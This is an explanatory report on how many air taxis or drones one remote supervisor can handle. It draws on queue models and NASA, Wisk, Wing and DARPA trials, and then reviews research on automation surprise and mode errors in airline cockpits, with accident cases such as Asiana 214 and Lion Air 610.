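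The waits in the table are probably too long as well, because the formula assumes that call lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which many calls are very short and a few are very long. The recorded calls varied much less in length. With 12 aircraft they lasted 13.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 seconds, whereas in an exponential distribution the standard deviation equals the average. A more general queueing formula that accounts for the actual spread gives a mean wait of about 32 seconds instead of 56. The utilisation stays the same, so the six-to-ten range doesn't change.

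The formula also depends on calls arriving at random and independently. A single aircraft's calls are quite predictable because they come at fixed points on its route, but Saephan and Sadler argue that the combined calls of several aircraft at different points are close enough to random. Calls can still bunch together. In one simulated session with 12 aircraft, the pilot worked for eleven and a half minutes without a break, compared with a longest stretch of 59 seconds in a session with four. Some of the sessions with the lowest utilisation had the longest queues, because the calls came in dense groups separated by quiet periods. The assumption would fail completely if a storm made every aircraft call at once.

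The missing measurements between four and 12 aircraft matter much less. The trial recorded calls only for those two fleet sizes, so Saephan and Sadler estimated the service times in between. They based the shape of the curve on another study, in which calls became slightly shorter as pilots went from one aircraft to three and then five. But the service times for four and 12 aircraft differ by less than a second. If the true service time for eight aircraft lies between those two, utilisation is between 53 and 57 per cent.

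Together, these checks suggest that ten vehicles is too many for one person who does the whole job with today's voice procedures. They don't establish a better number, because nobody has measured how much time the rest of the job would take.

### Vehicles that cannot wait

The acceptable wait depends on what the vehicle is doing. An air taxi in cruise that needs a new arrival time can usually fly on for a minute while the supervisor finishes something else. If it is about to land and a ground vehicle drives onto the pad, a minute is far too long. A ground robot that gets no answer can often stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and at 110 knots it covers 3.4 km in a minute. Cummings and Mitchell note that designers can give a vehicle a backup plan for when nobody responds, though the mission will probably suffer. An air taxi might circle, which uses up the battery, or divert, which takes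 passengers somewhere other than their destination.

For urgent requests, the mean wait is a poor guide, because a few calls wait far longer than the average. In the queue model, the chance that a call waits longer than t seconds is

ρ × e^(−(1 − ρ)t/s).

With four air taxis, about 1.5 per cent of calls would wait longer than a minute, or roughly one an hour. With eight, 8 per cent would wait that long, or one every five minutes, although the mean wait is only 17 seconds. With 12, a third would. The real figures would be somewhat lower, again because real calls are more regular than the formula assumes, but they would rise just as steeply.

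Answering urgent calls first would help, but with four aircraft there is a 28 per cent chance that the pilot is already in the middle of another call. Two urgent calls can also arrive together. If a task cannot wait even a few seconds, the aircraft has to do it alone or someone else has to be free. This is why Boeing wants its aircraft to avoid collisions without asking for approval. Fan-out and queue models are useful for the remaining tasks, where a delay wastes time or battery charge but does not immediately endanger anyone.

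### Exceptions instead of aircraft

Saephan and Sadler report that the NASA working group has suggested that workload depends on the number of exceptions, the events that need a person to step in. The group thinks the number of aircraft, N, is the wrong thing to focus on. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) describes a proposal to write the ratio as m:E:N, with E for exceptions. At the same meeting, Julie Adams of Oregon State University presented a study of Wing's drone pilots in which workload hardly changed as the number of drones rose. She said communication requirements had more effect.

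Exceptions per hour correspond to the arrival rate in the queue model. Four air taxis produce about 70 radio calls an hour. If software handled nine out of ten calls, the pilot could supervise 40 air taxis and still handle only about 70 calls an hour. Each additional aircraft would still add calls, but the number of aircraft would matter much less than how often each one needs help.

The length of the interventions also matters. Software tends to take over the easy cases first, so the pilot would probably be left with the difficult ones. If each took a minute instead of 15 seconds, 70 of them would add up to an hour and ten minutes of work every hour. The working group has classified exceptions by seven characteristics, and in July 2025 it was preparing to simulate how they pile up when one person has to handle them.

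## What have trials with remote supervisors found?

In one NASA trial, pilots kept five simulated aircraft clear of other traffic almost as reliably as one, but they fell far behind on tasks that no alarm reminded them to do. In another, the radio calls for 12 air taxis raised pilots' workload nearly to the top of the scale. Wisk (2026) announced that a simulation with one supervisor and three aircraft had succeeded, but gave no results. People have also supervised much larger groups of missiles, parcel drones and small robots, which need less individual attention than air taxis and carry no passengers.

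### Twelve air taxis on the radio

The recorded calls used in the queue model came from a trial that Garrett Sadler and two colleagues ran at NASA's Ames Research Center in September 2022. Twelve licensed pilots managed four or 12 simulated air taxis and made all the calls to air traffic control. They spoke by radio in some sessions, sent text messages over a datalink in others, and used both in the rest.

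Saephan and Sadler report that pilots supervising 12 aircraft rated their workload near the top of the NASA Task Load Index. This fits the queue model, but errors such as using the wrong callsign or frequency were also common with four aircraft, when the pilots should have had plenty of free time. Overwork therefore can't be the only cause of the errors. Every flight passed through the areas of four control towers, so even four aircraft gave a pilot many chances to mix something up. The trial had no sessions with a single aircraft, so it doesn't show how many errors these pilots would have made with only one.

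Some pilots also failed to repeat a controller's instruction back, a safety check that lets the controller catch misunderstandings. This happened in 26 of the 1,117 voice exchanges that the researchers timed. In another 12, the pilot combined several calls, or calls for several aircraft, into one.

The researchers expected the method of communication to affect workload, but found no significant difference between voice, text and a mixture of the two. With only 12 pilots, they could have missed a modest difference. Pilots responded much faster by voice, but made the most errors that way. A company that replaced radio calls with text might therefore get fewer mistakes but slower answers, without making the supervisor's job feel any easier.

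Trained supervisors might do better than these pilots, who averaged about 5,000 hours in the cockpit but had little experience of flying from the ground. Only three had a drone certificate, and they averaged 28 hours with small drones. But the trial concentrated on radio calls, and a real supervisor would also have other work.

### Ten aircraft on one screen

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center developed MPATH, a ground control program that shows supervisors a map of the aircraft beside panels of information about their condition and nearby traffic. Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues first tested it with one aircraft per operator, as they report in *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*. Six operators flew simulated drones and seven flew real ones.

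The operators generally liked the program, but some had trouble with its alerts even when they had only one aircraft. They reported several needless error messages in a typical flight. One comment described a lost link that the operator did not notice until after the flight. The researchers warned that people who keep dismissing false alarms may start to dismiss real ones without reading them.

In 2022, an operator from the research team used the MPATH program to control one real and one simulated aircraft at the same time. This was a rehearsal rather than an experiment, but it exposed the risk of sending a command to the wrong aircraft. The team recommended that operators confirm which aircraft is selected before sending a command. It also wanted the program to show more about the aircraft the operator wasn't looking at.

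The Langley researchers presented further work in January 2026. According to Aerospace America, they flew five drones at once, each with its own supervisor, and then ran simulations in which one person monitored several aircraft. They also showed operators still pictures of how the screen would look with ten aircraft. The operators were concerned about the amount of information and said monitoring ten would leave much less attention for the rest of the ground station. The researchers concluded that going from four to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface.

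These objections are predictions, since the operators were responding to a still picture and not supervising ten aircraft. Other feedback applied to smaller numbers as well. Operators consistently said they could not monitor multiple vehicles at once and would have to leave routine work to the automation so they were free for emergencies. They therefore expected to deal with one problem at a time, which is also an assumption of the fan-out and queue models.

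Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the presentation, told the magazine that the researchers had "indicated firmly that more than four aircraft would be problematic". The passages that the magazine quotes from the paper only compare four aircraft with ten, on one particular interface, so they don't show whether five to nine would be. Michael Politowicz, one of the paper's authors, said that the number depends on what the operator has to do, and that he did not expect a single answer for all kinds of aircraft.

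Six months later, Brinkmann, the magazine's air taxi reporter, wrote that NASA had found that more than four aircraft "could overwhelm one person". That is closer to Stouffer's interpretation than to the quoted paper. The Langley work does not establish a limit of four, though four may turn out to be sensible.

### Wisk's simulation of 1:3

The simulation that Wisk announced in July 2026 was much closer to an air taxi supervisor's real job. Over four days, Wisk's supervisors watched simulated flights between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport in California, about 65 km apart. They worked in the company's laboratory, which was connected to a NASA control tower simulator. NASA provided the air traffic controllers, who talked to the supervisors and used today's tools and procedures.

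Wisk and NASA wrote the scenarios together and included emergencies. Annie Cheng, who manages Wisk's operations programme, told Brinkmann that an aircraft might abandon its approach and land somewhere else, and that one supervisor might get more than one emergency at a time. Simultaneous emergencies are an important test of 1:3, because a supervisor who can easily follow three aircraft flying normally might still struggle with two that need to divert.

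The teams recorded how quickly people responded to communications, how long tasks were delayed, and how well the supervisors understood the situation. They measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index and the Bedford scale. Wisk called the simulation a success that "substantiates the feasibility" of 1:3, but its announcement doesn't include any of these measurements or the number of supervisors. The company also declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated.

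The missing figures could support very different conclusions. For example, the Bedford workload score could have averaged a comfortable 3 but reached 8 whenever two aircraft had emergencies at the same time. Wisk could then truthfully report a low average workload, but a regulator would want to know what happened to the third aircraft during those emergencies. The announcement also doesn't mention a comparison with one supervisor per aircraft, which would help.

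Wisk also told Brinkmann that this was the first such study in controlled airspace. The pilots in the 2022 Ames trial had already requested clearances for four and 12 simulated air taxis through controlled airspace, although they did not use Wisk's system or procedures.

### Three and five aircraft in traffic

An earlier NASA study, *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, does provide detailed results for one person with three aircraft. Monk, Rorie and colleagues tested 15 active-duty drone pilots, whose flying experience was mostly military. Each pilot flew three 40-minute sessions, one with a single simulated Reaper drone, one with three and one with five. The pilots had to send the drones to places on a map, keep them circling there for four or five minutes, then send them elsewhere. Twice in each session, they also had to use a drone's camera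 to find something, such as a crashed aircraft.

Each session included six planned conflicts with other traffic. Software warned the pilot and showed which headings and altitudes were safe, but the pilot had to choose a manoeuvre and send it to the drone. A yellow alert left enough time to talk to air traffic control first, while a red one required immediate action. The main display showed traffic alerts for only one drone at a time, so a pilot with several drones often had to switch to the one in danger first.

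| Average result, except for conflicts | 1 drone | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in which a drone got too close to other traffic | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Seconds to respond to an alert | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Seconds off course after avoiding traffic | 46 | 60 | 70 |
| Seconds spent circling beyond the required time | 16 | 76 | 214 |
| Missions completed per session | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

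The pilots protected their drones from traffic well in all three conditions. When only one drone was in conflict, response times did not differ significantly with the number of drones each pilot controlled. But there were too few failures to compare the ratios precisely. If the conflicts were independent, no failures in 86 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3.4 per cent, and two in 89 with a rate of up to about 7 per cent (both with 95 per cent confidence). Only one of the three failures happened because the pilot responded too late. In the other two, the pilot avoided the traffic but returned to course too soon.

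Pilots had more trouble with two simultaneous conflicts. They responded in about 17 seconds for the drone they had selected and about 30 seconds for the other, because they usually finished with the first before turning to the second. Some did not notice the second conflict until its alert turned red and sounded again. They would not have had that reminder if the software had failed to detect the conflict.

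Delays were much longer in tasks with no alarm. Pilots had to watch a timer to know when a drone had circled long enough, and with five drones they overran by more than three and a half minutes on average. An overrun that long would use up scarce battery charge in an air taxi. No sound played when a drone could return to its route after a conflict, either. Many pilots turned to another drone during the manoeuvre and were slow to come back.

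A drone flown alone completed about three missions in a session, and so did each drone in a group of three. Adding a fourth and fifth drone raised the total by only 3.4 missions. Pilots said three was about the most they could comfortably manage on their own, which happens to match Wisk's ratio.

The match is weaker evidence for 1:3 than it looks, because these pilots did far more by hand than an air taxi supervisor would. They chose every destination, set up every circling pattern and avoided traffic themselves, whereas Wisk's aircraft would follow their routes and avoid collisions without help. About 70 per cent of the pilots said they would be comfortable with software that avoided urgent conflicts automatically. *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018), which presented the results, concluded that the number of drones one person can support depends largely on automation and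 the amount of work.

### Interruptions

A supervisor who concentrates on one aircraft may lose track of the others. *NASA Study* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024) describes the plan for DRACO, an experiment NASA designed to measure how much people forget. Participants with experience as pilots or drone operators watch ten-minute recordings of either two or four air taxis. The researchers chose these numbers to approximate Wisk's three aircraft per supervisor.

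A memory test occasionally interrupts the recording. A shape appears in one place after another, and the participant has to decide whether each position matches the one three steps earlier. This is hard enough to stop people from going over the aircraft's positions in their heads. The researchers vary how often the interruptions come and how long they last. Three times per session, they stop and ask questions such as how high an aircraft is or which block of airspace it will enter next.

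Chancey and Politowicz expected longer interruptions to make people forget more and four aircraft to be harder to follow than two. They also thought people who better understood how the whole operation works might be less affected. For example, someone who knows that every aircraft on a route descends at the same point could work out an aircraft's altitude without remembering it.

In an earlier experiment, from 2014, students watched one, two or three videos. Interruptions worsened their understanding of the situation but did not significantly affect how well they noticed individual details. A supervisor affected in the same way might remember that a battery was at 40 per cent but forget why that mattered, which could be dangerous.

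By October 2024, the researchers had tested eight of a planned 30 people and had no results to present. Their calculations suggested they needed 25 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 15 per cent difference in awareness, so they could easily miss a smaller effect. The participants also cannot control the aircraft, so the experiment can measure what they know after an interruption but not whether they would act on it in time.

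### How some people supervise dozens

The numbers from older experiments vary widely. Chancey and Politowicz list studies that arrived at two, four, five or eight aerial vehicles, and one with 12 missiles. They adopt an earlier researcher's answer, "it depends", to the question of how many one person can handle.

In their 2007 missile study, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise eight, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them in flight when urgent targets appeared. The participants' performance and situation awareness held up with 12 missiles but fell significantly with 16. Each missile flew itself, so the operator's main job was to decide which one to send to a new target. Unlike an air taxi, a missile doesn't have to land, and a late decision means a missed target rather than a crash with passengers on board.

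Wing's pilots have even less to do for each aircraft. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), by Julie Adams and colleagues, examined what affects these pilots apart from the number of drones. The pilots worked through ordinary operations, bad weather and encounters with one or two piloted aircraft. Aptima's summary of the results reports no major differences in workload or situation awareness when pilots covered between ten and 24 nests (drone bases). The limit under Wing's air carrier approval is six nests.

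The unusual events had small effects. Encountering one piloted aircraft raised workload moderately. Encountering two produced the lowest overall workload but also reduced situation awareness, which workload ratings alone would not have shown. Awareness was initially lowest when the weather changed, but it improved after the researchers gave pilots better briefings. The number of drones did not affect the pilots' performance.

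Adams also took part in a field experiment with more than 100 robots, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, which she wrote with Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker, describes one person directing a mix of small drones and ground vehicles at a military training site built to resemble a town. The researchers estimated this "swarm commander's" workload partly from wearable sensors. The estimates often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. The commander belonged to the team that had developed the system, so someone new to it might have had more difficulty.

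The commander could direct so many robots by giving orders to groups. For instance, a person can tell the swarm to watch a building, and the software chooses the robots and plans their routes. If 100 robots are working in five groups, the commander has five tasks to follow most of the time, so the number of robots exaggerates how many separate things the person is supervising.

Air taxi supervisors would have fewer chances to direct several aircraft with one command. They could delay every departure to a closed vertiport this way, but aircraft already in the air might need different landing sites, depending on their position and battery charge. Each aircraft would also have its own passengers, who might fall ill or need an explanation.

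The swarm also doesn't need every robot. If five out of 100 break down, the other 95 can often finish the job, and the commander doesn't have to find out what went wrong with each one. An air taxi supervisor can't accept the loss of an aircraft in this way. The swarm experiment is good evidence that one person can direct a very large group towards a shared goal, but it provides little evidence about whether that person could get every member of the group back safely.

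### The results side by side

| Task | People : vehicles | Main measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making radio calls for air taxis (Ames, 2022) | 1:4 and 1:12 | Workload, errors, response times | Workload near the top of the scale with 12; errors common with both |
| Monitoring drones on a screen (Langley, 2026) | Several in simulation; 1:10 in still pictures | Operators' opinions | Ten would change the task and probably need a new interface |
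| Supervising air taxis in controlled airspace (Wisk and NASA, 2026) | 1:3 | Response times, awareness, workload | Wisk announced success without figures |
| Avoiding traffic during missions (Ames, 2018) | 1:1, 1:3 and 1:5 | Distance from traffic, delays | Traffic avoidance held up; tasks without alarms suffered |
| Watching air taxis despite interruptions (DRACO, 2024) | 1:2 and 1:4 | Situation awareness | No results as of October 2024 |
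| Supervising parcel drones (Wing, 2024) | One pilot for 10 to 24 nests | Workload, awareness | Little change as numbers rose |
| Redirecting missiles (US Navy personnel, 2007) | 1:8, 1:12 and 1:16 | Performance, awareness | Both fell significantly with 16 |
| Directing a robot swarm (DARPA) | More than 1:100 | Estimated workload, missions | Frequent overload, but missions completed |

The trials' results can't be compared directly, because the work involved in supervising one vehicle varied so much between them. The most relevant warning for Wisk's ratio of one supervisor to three aircraft comes from the 2018 Ames trial. Even with three aircraft, there were delays when pilots had to remember routine steps without a prompt.

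### Rare failures in a simulator

A simulator can quickly show that a ratio of aircraft to supervisors is too high, since people fall behind within minutes. Showing that a ratio is safe is much harder, partly because a simulator only produces failures that someone has programmed. If engineers have not realised that a software update could make an aircraft misread its battery, no supervisor will face that problem in a trial.

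The researchers also have to make failures far more common than they would be in service. The drone pilots in the traffic study had six conflicts in 40 minutes. They had just practised, and they knew that the researchers were testing how they dealt with traffic. A supervisor near the end of an uneventful shift would probably be less ready.

Longer trials would solve only part of this problem. To show with 95 per cent confidence that supervisors mishandle fewer than one emergency in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 emergencies in a row without a mistake. At six per session, that would take 500 sessions. A well-funded programme could run that many, but it would measure only how people respond to emergencies they expect every few minutes.

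Suppose a serious fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours. A supervisor who watched three air taxis for seven hours a day would cover 21 flight hours per shift. They would see such a fault about once in 4,800 shifts, or roughly once every 20 years at 230 shifts a year.

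## What is automation surprise, and what causes it?

An automation surprise happens when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. Usually the automation is working as its designers intended, but the operator has a different idea of what it is set up to do. Most of the research comes from airline cockpits, where two pilots watch one aircraft.

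Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings defined the term "automation surprise" in 1997. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), Woods and Sarter apply it to an airliner's autoflight system, which includes the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight computer. They also extend the researcher Earl Wiener's list of questions that pilots typically ask when surprised: what is the automation doing, why did it do that, what will it do next, and how did we get into this mode?

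### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a setting that determines what the automation controls and which target it aims for. An autopilot might hold a rate of climb in one mode, and in another hold a speed and let the rate of climb vary. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, count at least five ways to make a Boeing 737-300 change altitude. Pilots can choose whichever suits the situation, but they have to remember how each behaves and which is active.

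A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the mode the automation is in. Sarter and Woods give the example of a cockpit where pilots enter either a vertical speed or an angle of descent on the same display, and the two look almost identical. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 with such a display flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to descend at 3.3 degrees but had instead commanded 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast.

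### How a surprise develops

The automation sometimes changes mode without a command from the pilot. Suppose a 737 pilot tells the autopilot to climb at 3,000 feet per minute. The aircraft can't sustain that rate and starts to lose speed, so the automation protects the speed by switching to a mode that lets the climb rate vary. The most direct sign is a new abbreviation on one of the pilot's displays. A pilot who doesn't know that the automation can switch by itself has no reason to look for the abbreviation, and may notice the change only when the climb rate drops.

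According to Woods and Sarter, automation is most likely to surprise pilots when it acts without an immediate command, its displays give weak feedback, and the pilot only partly understands how it works. The last two problems reinforce each other, because pilots who never see a mode change cannot learn from experience what triggers it, so they will not expect it next time.

Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discover their misunderstanding of the automation from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. For instance, they may notice it when the aircraft flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

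In February 1990, an A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 people, after a particularly obscure mode change. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Doing so at that point also activated a mode called open descent, which set the engines to idle. The crew did not discover this until ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

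### What pilots miss in simulators

Sarter and Woods began by asking the 887 pilots who flew one airline's 737-300s about their flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route. Of the 135 who replied, 67 per cent agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Surprises were more common among pilots who were new to this kind of cockpit (72 per cent) than among those who had used one before (42 per cent). These figures may be too high for pilots in general, since those who had trouble with the system were probably more likely to reply.

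The largest group of problems the pilots described concerned the function that plans and flies a descent. In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to cruise at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, but the crew had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the display showed the descent beginning, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. After the pilots worked out what was wrong and started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to catch up.

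Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews soon mastered the routine procedures, but even late in their training they had trouble tracking mode changes they had not commanded. The researchers used these problems to design an experiment.

Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller. During quiet moments, the researchers asked the pilots what the automation was about to do or how they would handle an unexpected event.

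| What the pilot had to know | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| To abort a take-off at 40 knots, disconnect the autothrottle | 4 |
| Which two main mode labels appear during the take-off run | 5 |
| At what altitude the go-around mode becomes available during landing | 5 |
| All three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |
| How the system controls speed in one common type of descent | 9 |

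The first question concerned an emergency. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again if the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen pilots left out disconnecting it, and one of the four who included that step did not know why it was necessary. However, the pilots were only describing what they would do, and two of them said they would have held the throttles back by hand anyway.

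Fewer than a third of the pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, so many of the gaps in their knowledge would rarely show up on an ordinary flight. Some pilots had not been aware of these gaps. "I never knew that I did not know this," one told the researchers afterwards.

The simulation also tested whether pilots would notice a problem without being asked. When the aircraft was at about 3,000 feet on its final approach, the researchers switched off the radio signal that guides it down to the runway. Some symbols disappeared from the main display, and a warning flag appeared only on a separate standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, although they were looking at the main display. At a typical descent rate of 700 feet per minute, an aircraft at 3,000 feet reaches the ground in about four minutes.

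Some pilots also entered a new target without activating the mode that would make the aircraft follow it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. They seem to have expected the automation to understand, as a colleague would, that they wanted to fly to the altitude they had entered.

In a later study, researchers from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now?*). At a few points they displayed a false mode to see whether the pilot would notice. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode labels. They often missed automatic mode changes, and often did not check that a mode they had selected themselves was active. Some pilots saw the label but did not work out what it meant for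 the aircraft.

A surprise can be hard to understand even with plenty of time to think. *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, analysed 178 questionnaires in which airline pilots explained surprising events. In the easiest case, an aircraft overshot the radio beam leading to the runway after a sharp turn, much as it might have with a person flying, and 83 per cent of pilots gave only correct explanations. Just 21 per cent did so for an aircraft that missed the altitude limits on a programmed descent, where the computer's calculations were hidden.

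About half could explain why an aircraft might keep climbing if a pilot changed the target altitude just as the aircraft was about to level off. The pilot at Bangalore similarly changed the target at the wrong moment.

Pilots with more flying hours or more experience with automation did no better in Mauro and colleagues' study. Sarter and Woods, however, found that experienced pilots reported fewer surprises and made fewer mistakes in some tasks. These findings may both be right, because a pilot can learn which functions to avoid, or what usually happens next, without learning why. That knowledge would prevent many surprises but would not help much to explain a new one.

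### Much authority and little feedback

Pilots and instructors told Woods and Sarter about automation that was "strong but sometimes silent". The more an automated system can do without approval, the further a misunderstanding can develop before anyone has to make a decision. If an autopilot needed permission for every turn and change of altitude, its next request might reveal that the pilot had programmed the wrong route. An autopilot that can fly the whole descent may give no such warning, so the pilot has to catch the mistake from the displays.

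Pilots still made mode errors and were surprised by automation when it became more capable. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, found this when they tested pilots in a simulator of the A320, then one of the most automated airliners. There also seemed to be more situations in which pilots could step in late or not at all. Sarter and Woods suggested that this was because the aircraft did more by itself and its systems were more closely connected.

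Pilots are more likely to miss mode changes because these happen most often during climb and descent, when pilots are also talking to controllers and preparing for the next phase of flight. Wiener called automation "clumsy" if it saved work in quiet periods but added work in busy ones.

MCAS, an automated function involved in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, could move a large control surface on the tail to push the nose down if the aircraft appeared to be pitching up too steeply. It relied on a single sensor, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing had left it out of the manuals, expecting pilots to recognise any malfunction as a more familiar fault in the tail controls. On October 29, 2018, a faulty reading triggered it on Lion Air Flight 610, and all 189 people on board died.

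The Lion Air pilots had no way to know which system they were fighting. They got plenty of feedback, including a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, but none of it identified MCAS. After the crash, Boeing told airlines about the function and the FAA ordered them to add instructions to their manuals. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed the following March after a similar failure, killing 157 people. Pilots need to be told that a function exists, but that may not be enough when they have to diagnose a failure in seconds.

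### Asiana 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 flying as Asiana Flight 214 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died, according to *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The weather was good and the aircraft was working. The pilot flying was an experienced captain but had fewer than 50 hours in the 777. An instructor sat beside him, and a third pilot was observing.

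The crew had agreed to keep their speed at 180 knots until they were five nautical miles (about 9 km) from the runway. They managed the descent badly and were well above the normal path at that point. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change speed. This mode takes the aircraft to the altitude selected on the control panel, which the crew had set to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing and climb. The NTSB explains that the aircraft began to climb because it was below the selected altitude.

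The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That stopped the climb but also put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it no longer controlled the speed. He then lowered the nose. None of the three pilots noticed the change to HOLD, according to the investigators' account in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would still prevent the aircraft from getting too slow. In several other modes it would have, by switching itself back on when the speed fell too low, but this protection did not work in HOLD. His action therefore had an unintended consequence, and the only direct sign of it was a mode label.

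Asiana's rules required the crew to check at 500 feet that the approach was stable. At that height, the aircraft was close to the correct path and its speed had just reached the target of 137 knots. But the aircraft was still slowing because the engines were at idle. The Flight Safety Foundation calls these favourable indications deceptive and points out that the thrust setting and the rapid descent should have warned the crew.

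The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. Its speed had fallen to about 103 knots, 34 knots below the target.

The mode change explains why the pilots did not expect the speed to fall, but not why none of them saw it falling, since their displays showed the airspeed throughout. The NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of the speed. It said the complexity of the automation and shortcomings in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training were contributing factors. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014), the agency's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted".

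### How often automation problems appear in incident data

The FAA began a broad review of cockpit automation after an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, killing 264 people. During the approach, a pilot accidentally activated the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew then pushed the nose down while the autopilot adjusted the tail to raise it. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) describes this as a breakdown between crew and automation and warns that such problems were not limited to one manufacturer or airline.

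The journalist David Learmount reported that the 1996 team found pilots "too frequently had limited understanding" of what the automation could do and how it behaved. The team also "frequently heard" about surprises, according to the training material *Understanding Autoflight*. These findings show that the problem was widespread, but they don't measure how often it happened per flight.

*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), a second review by a joint working group of regulators, companies and researchers, found mode selection errors in 27 per cent of the accidents it examined. The group was studying how crews manage an aircraft's path, so the figure does not apply to all airline accidents.

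The group also used reports from observers who ride in cockpits on ordinary flights. Among flights where these observers rated the crew's use of automation as poor or marginal during climb or descent, the crew's use of modes had contributed to the problem in more than 40 per cent. The group emphasised that automation had made flying much safer overall, and that pilots often prevented problems from becoming serious.

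Since 1996, manufacturers had changed some displays and airlines had emphasized modes more in training. Some airlines had pilots call out every mode change, but others found this distracting. The working group judged these measures only partly successful. Pilots who avoided confusion did so mainly by thinking ahead about what a mode would do and briefing each other on it, beyond what the procedures required. Several airlines thought they had focused so much on mode labels that pilots might pay too little attention to where the aircraft was going.

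The two reviews are not entirely independent of the earlier research, because Woods and Sarter contributed to the first and were members of the working group for the second. But the reviews also drew on accident investigations, incident reports and interviews with airlines, so their conclusions do not depend only on the two researchers' experiments.

### A dispute over the concept

Researchers disagree about whether automation surprises are best understood as lapses by individual pilots. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) contrasts two explanations. In the first, which he calls normative, the pilot should have known the mode but did not monitor it properly or misunderstood the system. The second is based on sensemaking, the process of fitting what one sees into a plausible explanation. In this view, people always work from a partial picture built from displays, colleagues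 and the automation's behaviour. They are surprised when something no longer fits, and then have to find a better explanation while still flying the aircraft.

On the normative explanation, the Asiana crew should have noticed the word HOLD and the idle engines when they checked at 500 feet. The sensemaking explanation adds that a correct speed and a nearly correct path fitted their belief that the autothrottle was working. The first explanation suggests training pilots to check more carefully, while the second suggests making it easier for them to see when a belief is wrong.

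In 2017, Robert de Boer and Sidney Dekker compared both explanations with survey data from airline pilots and found that sensemaking fitted the data better. In a related paper, de Boer and Karel Hurts reported that 200 Dutch airline pilots experienced an average of three automation surprises a year. Fewer than 10 per cent of the cases they examined put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude. De Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot had a surprise serious enough to report only once every one to three years.

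Surprises seem less alarming in these figures than in the accidents, but the figures include only the surprises that pilots noticed and remembered. If a mode changes unnoticed and then changes back without affecting the flight, nobody is surprised, so pilots can miss many mode changes in a simulator and still report only three surprises a year.

Sarter and Woods (2000) disagree with de Boer and Dekker less than it first appears. They also say that poor awareness of modes is "not simply a pilot problem" but a breakdown in coordination between people and machines. They differ mainly in method, since Sarter and Woods's experiments compare pilots' answers with what the researchers consider correct. That is a good way to find out which rules pilots do not know, but it is less useful for understanding why a crew's interpretation seemed reasonable at the time.

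### Several aircraft in different modes

Published results from trials in which one person supervised several aircraft cover workload, delays and radio errors, but not whether the supervisor knew which mode each aircraft was in. The effect of adding aircraft on this awareness therefore has to be inferred from research on single cockpits.

Mode errors could become easier to make, because the same command might have different effects on different aircraft. Suppose a controller tells a supervisor to send two air taxis to a lower altitude. The one in cruise might descend at once, while the one on approach might use the new altitude only if it aborts its landing. A supervisor who had just dealt with the first could easily expect the second to respond the same way.

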